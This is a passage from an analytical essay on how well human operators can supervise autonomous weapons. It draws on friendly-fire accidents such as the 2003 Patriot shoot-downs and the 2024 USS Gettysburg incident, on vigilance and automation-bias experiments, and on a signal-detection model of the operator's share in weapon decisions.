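A supervising operator may be less independent than they seem, because one software error can mislead both the weapon and the display the operator checks. In the Tornado shoot-down, the operator had accepted the machine's identification, so Scharre seems too generous in describing the operator as one of three independent safeguards that failed.

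### Rare errors over millions of encounters

Scharre points out that policymakers would probably reject a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of firing on its own side, but might accept one with a chance of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 9.5 percent after 1,000 encounters, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. In a campaign with 3 million encounters, 300 errors would be expected. The rate sounds safe because people tend to think of a single encounter.

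Those 300 errors would occur only if nobody changed anything after the early ones. If they were spread evenly over a 30-day campaign, one would occur every 2.4 hours somewhere in the force. An operator could easily stop a single weapon before its next error, so supervision would look excellent to each operator. The errors would continue elsewhere until someone withdrew or repaired all the weapons. If that took three days, about 30 more would occur.

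Organisations take far longer to correct a fault than operators do. Waymo began installing its fix nine days after the two collisions and finished 32 days after them, even though it owned every affected car and could update the software itself. A military could act much sooner by ordering crews to stop using automatic mode, but it would first have to recognise the common fault, and its defence would be weaker until the fault was fixed.

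An average error rate can also hide the fact that errors are concentrated in one situation. A weapon might work perfectly except against one type of aircraft on one approach path, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of its encounters. Its average error rate would be the same as that of a weapon that fails at random once in 10,000 encounters, but all of its errors would affect the same few squadrons.

### Can a careful organisation prevent these failures?

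The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can deal with it.

His best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. In Scharre's retelling, all this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours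 and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

A supervised weapon in automatic mode is tightly coupled, because the next engagement begins unless someone stops it. Requiring approval for each shot adds slack. Adding safeguards does not always help, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Backups add parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and they can encourage people to take more risks. For instance, a commander might switch to automatic mode sooner because an operator will be watching.

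Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to groups such as air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews, who do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations worry constantly about small failures, learn from near misses and let people on the spot respond to surprises.

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after losing USS Thresher in 1963. The programme sets strict standards for design, materials, construction and testing. Scharre quotes a rear admiral's 2003 testimony that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost only one, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference, although submarines also improved in other ways over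 those decades.

Scharre doubts that militaries could apply American submarine safety standards to all autonomous weapons. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, so the American record is unusual even among submarine fleets. Software is also harder to certify than a hull, because inspectors can examine welds and test pipes under pressure but cannot test a targeting program in every situation where it might be used, and an enemy will look for the situations they missed.

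Perrow's theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen, so SUBSAFE does not refute it. A programme like SUBSAFE might make the first failure much rarer, but when one launcher did fail, the others would still have the same fault.

According to the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the two theories, which UNIDIR reproduces, complex systems need people on the spot who can make their own decisions, whereas tightly coupled systems need central control. Dividing the job would partly resolve this conflict for supervised weapons. Each crew could have the authority to stop its own weapon without asking, while a central command could stop every weapon with the same software.

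### Do people make the same mistake together?

Scharre argues that human diversity protects against mass errors. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Identical machines given the same input may well all make the same mistake.

The argument is persuasive for thousands of people who make their own observations, but weaker for a crew whose members all look at the same display. If the display shows a friendly jet as a missile, five people may agree that it is a missile, and they may make the same mistake about the next jet. People can make such mistakes more than once in quick succession. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, according to congressional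 figures reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

Shared training can also make operators respond alike. After the Patriot shoot-downs, an Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among those who worked with it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. If every crew has learned to trust the system this way, having a different person in each control station adds little protection.

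Having different people supervise the weapons protects best when they have different information and feel free to disagree with the machine. Petrov had no better data than his computer, but he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start. Networks that give every battery the same air picture help crews find real threats, but they also let one false track mislead all the crews at once.

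## What do real accidents show about the time to correction?

Accident reports usually record when a weapon fired, and sometimes how long the crew had to decide. They seldom record when the crew realised its mistake, which is the figure most needed to estimate correction time. The best record of it comes from the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired at two American jets in December 2024. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are better known, but they show more about why operators fail to notice errors than about how fast they correct them.

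### Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements

The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 brought Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

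Two of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the same count. With so few engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from 2 to 52 percent. The share also depends on how often the enemy attacks. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 percent.

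The 18 percent still matters to an operator because it means that nearly one in five missile launches in that campaign targeted friendly forces. The crews had no way of knowing this, and they had been trained to trust the software.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. According to the board of inquiry's findings, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on its display, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had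 about one minute to decide. It fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

The aircraft looked like a missile because of the way it was flying. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) compares the two sides' actions over time, and the misclassification happened as the descent began. The Patriot computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

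This was a semi-autonomous engagement, in which the computer made the wrong identification and a person approved it. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile and had time to decide whether to. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", which fits the identification but not the decision to fire. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating in "autonomous mode", but the British board used "autonomous" to describe a battery working without a direct link to its battalion headquarters. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

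Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board believed that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly and engage early because a crew that waits too long when a real anti-radiation missile is coming may not survive.

The first sign of trouble came long before that minute, and the Patriot crew was in no position to see it. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during its whole mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. The Patriot crew could also have challenged the aircraft with a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had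 loaded those codes into the battery. (A transponder without power might not have answered that challenge either.)

The American and British investigators explained the accident differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed both the transponder and the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, since some transponders will always fail.

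None of these accounts records when the crew learned what it had hit, so nobody can work out the correction time. The crew wrongly engaged one aircraft, and there was probably no second one it might have engaged by mistake. The other Tornado in the pair returned safely.

### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot fired. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with hardly any points at which operators can influence an engagement. As a workaround, the commanders had batteries stay in automatic mode, which they needed against ballistic missiles, but keep their launchers on standby. The computer could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to "ready".

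This safeguard failed about ten days later, in the accident with the false ballistic missile track described earlier. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, ordered the launchers brought to ready. The missile's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the jet's pilot was the third airman to die.

The F/A-18, unlike the Tornado, was shot down by a human-supervised autonomous weapon. Nobody decided to launch, but because the weapon was on standby, an order to prepare it also allowed it to fire. Standby worked as a safeguard only as long as everyone in the chain of command remembered that an order to prepare would have this effect.

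Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so the crew may still have had a chance to save the aircraft after the launch. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18, because it believed it had fired at a ballistic missile. Even if the board was right about the evidence, the crew would have had to take in an unexpected launch, doubt the track on its screen and send the abort command before the missile reached the aircraft.

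The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not launch again in that campaign. Getting permission often takes longer than a crew has to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order in effect stopped the Patriots from defending against them. The order did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came. A false stop usually halts one weapon for a few minutes, but this order risked the missile defence of a whole invasion force.

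The coalition corrected the problem only after ten days and the loss of a second aircraft. One battery misclassified a real aircraft and the other reacted to an object that wasn't there, so a fix for the first fault would not have prevented the second accident. In both accidents, the crew believed the track on its display.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot battery

In the third Patriot accident of the war, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the pilot attacked a radar in response.

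The Patriot did not fire, so there was no unintended engagement by the weapon and no correction time to measure. The battery's mode is also unclear. If it was about to fire, the pilot ended the engagement sooner than the battery's own crew did. More probably, the crew never intended to shoot, and the pilot had no way to tell. A pilot threatened by a radar has the same few seconds to judge whether it is hostile as a crew facing an aircraft has, and no better information.

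### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The crew did not know the rest of the group well. They had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and had taken no part in planning the attack.

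Several problems coincided as the jets returned. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists a shift change in the cruiser's combat information centre, a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage, and faults in the ship's IFF system and in the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new shift did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, and the watch team mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

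The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times drew on it for the most precise account of the timing, in Zulu time (UTC), which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea:

| Time on 21 December (Zulu) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, was down |
| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The cruiser's radar returned to full coverage after the helicopter landing |
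| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s, hitting the first and missing the second |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the system had shown an anti-ship missile; a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us" |
| 11:25 to almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire |
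| No published time | Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire |

The captain of the cruiser decided to fire, so this was not a case of a supervised weapon acting by itself. The accident is still the best available evidence on correction times, because the investigators recorded both the first doubt and the delay that followed.

Somebody noticed the mistake in the same minute as the first shot, but the order to stop took almost five minutes. Most of the time in the earlier sum therefore went to deciding and acting. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread among the staff, but the officer who could have ordered a stop in response did not. A better display for the legal officer would not have shortened the delay.

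Even a fairly quick order would have come too late to prevent the second shot, because the second jet was only about a minute behind the first. In that minute, someone would have had to notice the error, convince the right officer and contact the cruiser. With one friendly jet a minute and a delay of just under five minutes, the formula gives a maximum of five wrong engagements, compared with the two that Gettysburg made.

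The order came about four minutes after the cruiser last fired, so it cannot explain why the cruiser stopped there. Neither Air Force Times nor Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) explains why the crew held its fire on the third jet. The crew may have recognised the aircraft, heard the radio calls or not finished the steps before launch. Supervision worked on the third attempt if the crew recognised the aircraft, but if the crew was merely slow, the third jet escaped by luck.

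### Did anyone try to abort the second missile?

The crew of the second jet watched the missile turn towards them and switched on their afterburners. They had seen what happened to the first jet and were ready to eject, but the pilot decided to wait a moment. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one to two plane lengths behind them before falling into the sea. The Aviationist puts the miss distance at 100 feet.

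It is unclear whether the cruiser helped. A few days after the accident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later, The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without saying who or what deactivated it. TWZ, which quotes the aircrew at length, mentions no abort but reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

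A deliberate abort would matter because it would mean someone on the cruiser had corrected an error within the missile's flight time, but the evidence for one is weak. A missile that has run out of fuel and is chasing an accelerating jet can miss without being aborted, and the safest assumption is that this one did.

### The people who knew

The investigators found that the strike group's watch teams "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted by Task & Purpose. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

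Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same type, had described some of this ten months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on people who knew parts of the story, so his details are less certain than the Navy's. By his account, one operator on Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar picture. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

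If Eyer is right, at least three people had the correct answer, and none of them stopped the shot. A fourth observer would probably not have helped much. The rules that night also made it harder to speak up. With the group under attack, the cruiser had orders to shoot down anything it had not positively identified as friendly, so an unknown contact counted as a target. The Patriot computer had similarly counted the Tornado's missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. In both cases a person approved the shot, but a broken radio or a lost message was enough to make approval the expected answer.

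The cruiser also had an automatic safeguard. Its missile system challenges a target just before launch and does not fire if it gets a valid friendly reply. Eyer writes that software faults sometimes delayed these replies inside the ship's computers, and that nobody had told the crew. That would explain how one fault could both mislead the operators and disable the block on firing. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet, TWZ reported, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system since the accident.

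The Navy's official summary leaves all this out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Those were real problems, but anyone who read only the summary would conclude that the crew misread working equipment.

### When a single burst does the damage

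Missiles leave the launcher one at a time, so a crew has at least some chance to step in before the next one, but it often has no such chance between a gun's shots. In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels swung away from its target area, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14 others.

Accounts disagree about why the gun fired and for how long. Early press reports blamed its computer, while the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. In one version the gun fired 15 to 20 rounds, and in another it emptied two 250-round magazines. Guns of this type fire about 18 rounds a second from both barrels together, so the firing would have lasted about one second in the first version and nearly half a minute in the second. Nobody could have reacted within one second, but in half a minute a person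 next to the gun might have had time to cut the power. One early report described an officer who tried to shut the gun down and failed.

The mechanical explanation seems more likely, because the ministry, unlike the first reporters, had the gun to examine. If so, the accident was not an autonomous targeting error, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it as one. It is still relevant to correction time, because a stuck or broken part can make a gun as dangerous as bad software can, and the person supervising it has the same second to respond.

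Two accidents with Phalanx guns are better examples of weapons under human supervision. In October 1989, USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a practice drone. The gun hit the drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea, and some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it locked onto chaff, metallic strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Four of the gun's rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one.

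A Phalanx of that period fired about 50 rounds a second, so an operator who took two seconds to react would have let it fire about 100. On El Paso, the operator would also have had to recognise that a correct engagement had become a wrong one, although the target and the gun's behaviour were the same as a moment before.

### Kuwait, March 2026

In March 2026 a human fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, the largest number of wrong engagements in any of these accidents.

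New Lines Magazine groups the accident with the Gettysburg and 2003 Patriot cases, and argues that the fog of war is a poor excuse for militaries with billion-dollar technology. The Gettysburg accident suggests otherwise, because much of the confusion on the cruiser came from the technology itself, including a data network that kept failing and an identification system whose faults the operators could not see.

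If the reports are right, having a person decide on each shot did not prevent a second or third mistake. A pilot who has just shot down what seems to be an enemy jet has reason to expect more of them. No timeline has been published, so it is unclear whether the pilot had seconds or minutes between shots, or whether anyone was calling on the radio.

### The accidents compared

| Accident | Who or what fired | First available sign of the error | Correction | Wrong engagements | What ended the firing |
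|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, USS El Paso, 1989 | The gun, re-engaging a falling drone | The drone was already falling | Too late | 1 | Not clear |
| Phalanx, USS Jarrett, 1991 | The gun, in automatic mode | The gun locked onto chaff | Too late | 1 | The burst ended |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The crew, on the computer's identification | The aircraft had not answered IFF challenges | No published time | 1 | Probably no other aircraft matched the criteria |
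| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | The battery, in automatic mode | An unexpected launch | No abort before impact | 1 | The Air Force withdrew the authority to fire |
| Patriot and F-16, 2003 | The F-16's pilot | Not clear | None | 0 by the Patriot | The pilot's attack |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | The gun, through a disputed malfunction | The gun swung out of its arc | Too late | 1 burst, 9 deaths | The burst ended or the magazines ran out |
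| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew, on the captain's decision | Friendly tracks and a radio call within a minute | Order after almost 5 minutes | 2, of which 1 hit | Not clear; the crew held fire on a third jet |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a fighter pilot | No published account | No published time | 3 | Not clear |

No supervising operator in the table is known to have stopped a weapon between its first and second wrong engagements, but most of the weapons never had a second wrong target to shoot at. In the two accidents that did involve several targets, Gettysburg and Kuwait, a person chose to fire. The table therefore contains no clear example of repeated errors by a weapon that fires without approval, so it cannot show how well supervision limits them.

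Averaging the delays would also be wrong. Only Gettysburg's was measured, and it was the time a staff officer needed to give an order, which is a different task from pressing a stop button beside a Phalanx. A crew in the same room as the controls might stop the weapon in seconds, while a drone operator supervising a dozen aircraft might take longer than five minutes.

Secrecy makes the sample of known cases both smaller and more biased. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot findings and kept the full report classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its 152 pages on Gettysburg. Militaries also have little reason to publish cases in which an operator stopped a weapon in time, since there is no damage to explain. The cases that become public are mostly ones in which correction failed, so they make operators look worse than they are, by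 an unknown amount.

Near misses would help correct this, and some records of them probably exist. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, and wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred during Army tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Such tests could provide much better data on correction times than any accident, because the testers know exactly when the error began and can record everything the crew does next.

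## How quickly do people notice that an automated system is failing?

Accident reports seldom show when a crew realised its mistake, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Most of these count how many failures people catch before a deadline, and few give a time in seconds that a navy could put into the damage formula. People with nothing else to do catch failures very reliably, but busy people whose automation has behaved the same way for 20 minutes miss far more.

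### Why a failing weapon is hard to spot

Operators see very few failures. If a weapon misidentifies one aircraft in every 10,000 encounters and its operator watches 20 encounters a day, the first mistake will come after 500 days on average. By then the operator has spent 500 days watching the weapon identify aircraft correctly and has never seen what a mistake looks like.

The mistake also looks normal on the screen, whereas in a typical experiment a needle drifts out of its range and stays there until someone reacts. With a weapon, the first sign of trouble may come from outside, as in the Gettysburg accident, when the radio call came only after the cruiser had started firing.

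Automation can even hide a growing fault from its operator. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) cite the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that an automatic controller keeps correcting for the fault, so its readings stay normal until it is too late to act. Tracking software that fills gaps in radar data could have the same effect, showing the operator a smooth track while the data behind it gets worse.

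### How fast attention fades

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a dial like a clock face, with a pointer that made a small jump about once a second. Occasionally it made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. Sessions lasted two hours. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the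 first few minutes.

A 10 percent fall is small given the attention it has received. Someone who caught nine in ten signals at the start would still catch about eight. For a weapon operator, the rarity of failures probably matters more than the time on watch, because people are slower and less accurate when signals are rare and unpredictable.

The decline often happens because people want more evidence before they report a signal, rather than because their eyes are tired. Researchers call this amount of evidence the threshold, and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from everything else. In many experiments sensitivity held up and the threshold rose, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were. An operator in that state may well see something odd on the screen and dismiss it. Coffee and shorter shifts would not help much, since the operator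 is awake and has reasonably learned from experience to expect few signals.

Results conflict on whether people get worse at monitoring busy displays over time. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Operators watching an air-defence screen with dozens of tracks could show either pattern.

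Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). If Mackworth's curve applied to them, their performance would reach its lowest point within the first 5 percent of a 12-hour shift. Crews also rarely stand long watches at home, so they get little practice before they deploy.

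### Steady automation makes people stop checking

Mackworth's participants looked for the signals themselves, whereas a weapon supervisor checks a machine that looks for them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this kind of monitoring with 24 adults and a simple flight simulator.

The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge went wrong. The computer usually detected and fixed the problem, but sometimes it did nothing, and the participant then had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers had told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

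For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the faults that the computer missed. The group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80 percent of them, while the group with steady reliability stayed at a low rate. Reaction times did not differ, so the steady group was not simply responding more slowly and carefully.

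Then the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, so the participants had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The steady group improved but never caught up, which means that even a total failure did not fully restore its attention.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 participants in all. The difference in failure detection between steady and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

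So the people who missed failures could have seen them, but they had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more. The computer behaved the same way every time, which gave them no reason to move it back. Someone whose only job is to watch might do much better. But the Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed considered "double-hatting", in which one operator manages the system's settings and controls its fire at the same time, unavoidable.

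In the simulator, a fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds. But the 16-missile launcher described earlier would make three wrong engagements in that time and then keep making them.

It is less clear whether people monitor a very reliable machine less well than a mediocre one. The 1992 experiment found no difference between participants whose computer caught 14 faults and those whose computer caught 9, but these subgroups were small. Hawley and colleagues cite a later study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which found that more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. Both results are worrying for weapons, because a weapon that works correctly for months is more reliable and more consistent than the simulator's computer.

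### Does experience protect against automation bias?

Complacency of this kind overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, traces both to attention. The review describes two kinds of error, overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it and following the machine's advice when it is wrong. Following bad advice takes a deliberate act when a weapon needs approval but no act when it is only supervised, so a biased operator supervising a weapon looks the same as one who has checked and agreed.

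The review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, the highest. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias in firing decisions so heavily that they would not simply go along with the machine.

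The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, worried more about automation bias than the others. Highly experienced soldiers also said that operators could rely on the system too much in other ways, which they linked to fading vigilance over long shifts. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The ranking also reflects soldiers' beliefs about themselves, and people who trust a machine too much have trouble noticing it. The review is the better guide here, although drilling soldiers in one specific decision may well achieve more than the general warnings experimenters give.

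The soldiers' top answer also fits the review better than it first appears, because several of them attributed automation bias to not knowing enough. An operator who does not know that a maintenance fault can corrupt a track has no reason to question the track.

### Watching a robot get stuck

The robot experiment mentioned earlier, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, grouped its 27 participants by experience into eleven novices, eleven people with some background in AI or robotics, and five experienced people. They watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, and in each one the robot eventually got stuck at a point the researchers had planned. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, so differences in when they intervened came from the participants and not the robot.

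Novices usually stepped in when they saw an obvious cue, such as the robot stalling near a wall. The other two groups waited until closer to the planned failure.

This experiment measured how quickly people decide more than how quickly they notice a failure, because the robot failed in plain view, in every run, within a short session. Participants became more patient with experience. Waiting could save lives when a weapon needs approval to fire, as it probably would have saved the British Tornado in 2003, but a weapon in automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it.

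### When the operator knows less than the machine

Even an alert, unbiased operator may be unable to help. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats the operator and the machine as two imperfect detectors that each classify the same object as a target or non-target.

Each detector has a sensitivity, written d′, which is the distance between its average reading for a target and its average reading for anything else, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a sensitivity of 0 does no better than chance. Given equal numbers of enemies and friends, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 would sort about 69 percent of them correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 3 about 93 percent. Each detector also has a threshold, which depends on how common targets are and on which mistakes are worse.

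The machine classifies the object first. The operator then combines that verdict with their own reading and has the last word. An operator who knows that the machine is good will want strong evidence before overruling it. The model measures the operator's share of the outcome as

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon engages the object, Y is the machine's verdict, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The numerator is the uncertainty about the engagement that remains once the verdict is known. The share is 0 if the verdict fully determines whether the weapon will engage, and 1 if it provides no information about that.

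In the main example, one object in five is a target. The operator's share of the outcome drops below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. When both are equally good detectors, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent. When both are equally poor, it rises to between 60 and 80 percent because the machine's output is of little use.

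The model's formulas can also estimate how many mistakes an operator would catch. Suppose 200 enemy and 800 friendly objects approach, and the machine has a sensitivity of 3. As in the main example, mistakes about friendly objects count two-thirds as much as mistakes about enemies. The machine labels 176 enemies and 27 friendly objects as targets, and the operator may veto any of these 203.

| Operator's own sensitivity | Friendly objects saved, out of 27 | Enemies let through, out of 176 |
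|---|---|---|
| 0 (has only the machine's verdict) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 (as good as the machine) | 21 | 2 |

The operator with a sensitivity of 1 saves one friendly object in 27. The machine is right about 87 percent of the objects it labels as targets, and the operator's own reading is seldom strong enough to outweigh that, so the low rate is not a sign of laziness.

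An operator who fears friendly fire ten times as much as the designers did would veto far more often. With the same sensitivity of 1, that operator would save 19 of the 27 friendly objects but let 56 of the 176 enemies through. Douer and Meyer found that a more than tenfold difference in threshold raised the operator's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, even when the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator. So a large share shows that the operator affects the outcome, possibly by letting missiles through.

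The table assumes that the operator has separate information, such as a camera picture when the machine uses radar, but many operators have little or none. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion belongs in the top row, however skilled they are.

### What happens if the machine gets worse

The model assumes that the machine's quality stays constant and that the operator knows what it is. A fault breaks both assumptions. Suppose the machine starts labelling every friendly object as a target, while the operator trusts it as much as before. The operator with a sensitivity of 1 would veto about 4 percent of the wrong engagements. If each veto decision were independent, a 16-missile launcher would have a 54 percent chance of firing every missile at friendly aircraft without a veto. The operator with a sensitivity of 3 would veto 77 percent of the wrong engagements, and would nearly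 always veto one by the second or third shot.

A real operator would judge each shot in light of earlier ones. After several unexpected targets in a row, most people would begin to doubt the machine itself, and their threshold would change. That doubt matters because, as the calculation shows, an operator with poor information may never see a clearly wrong target but can still notice that there are suddenly far too many targets.

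### Approval and supervision in the model

Douer and Meyer found that an operator who must approve an attack can have the same share in determining the outcome as one who can only veto it. In both cases the operator has the same information and makes the final decision, and the only difference is whether the operator must act for the target to be engaged. They conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

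The equality holds only because the model ignores time, an acknowledged limitation. The model gives the supervisor as long as necessary to decide, whereas a real supervised weapon fires while the operator is still undecided. The model correctly shows that approval adds little when the person approving has only the machine's verdict to go on, but approval matters much more when an operator has good information and needs ten seconds to use it.

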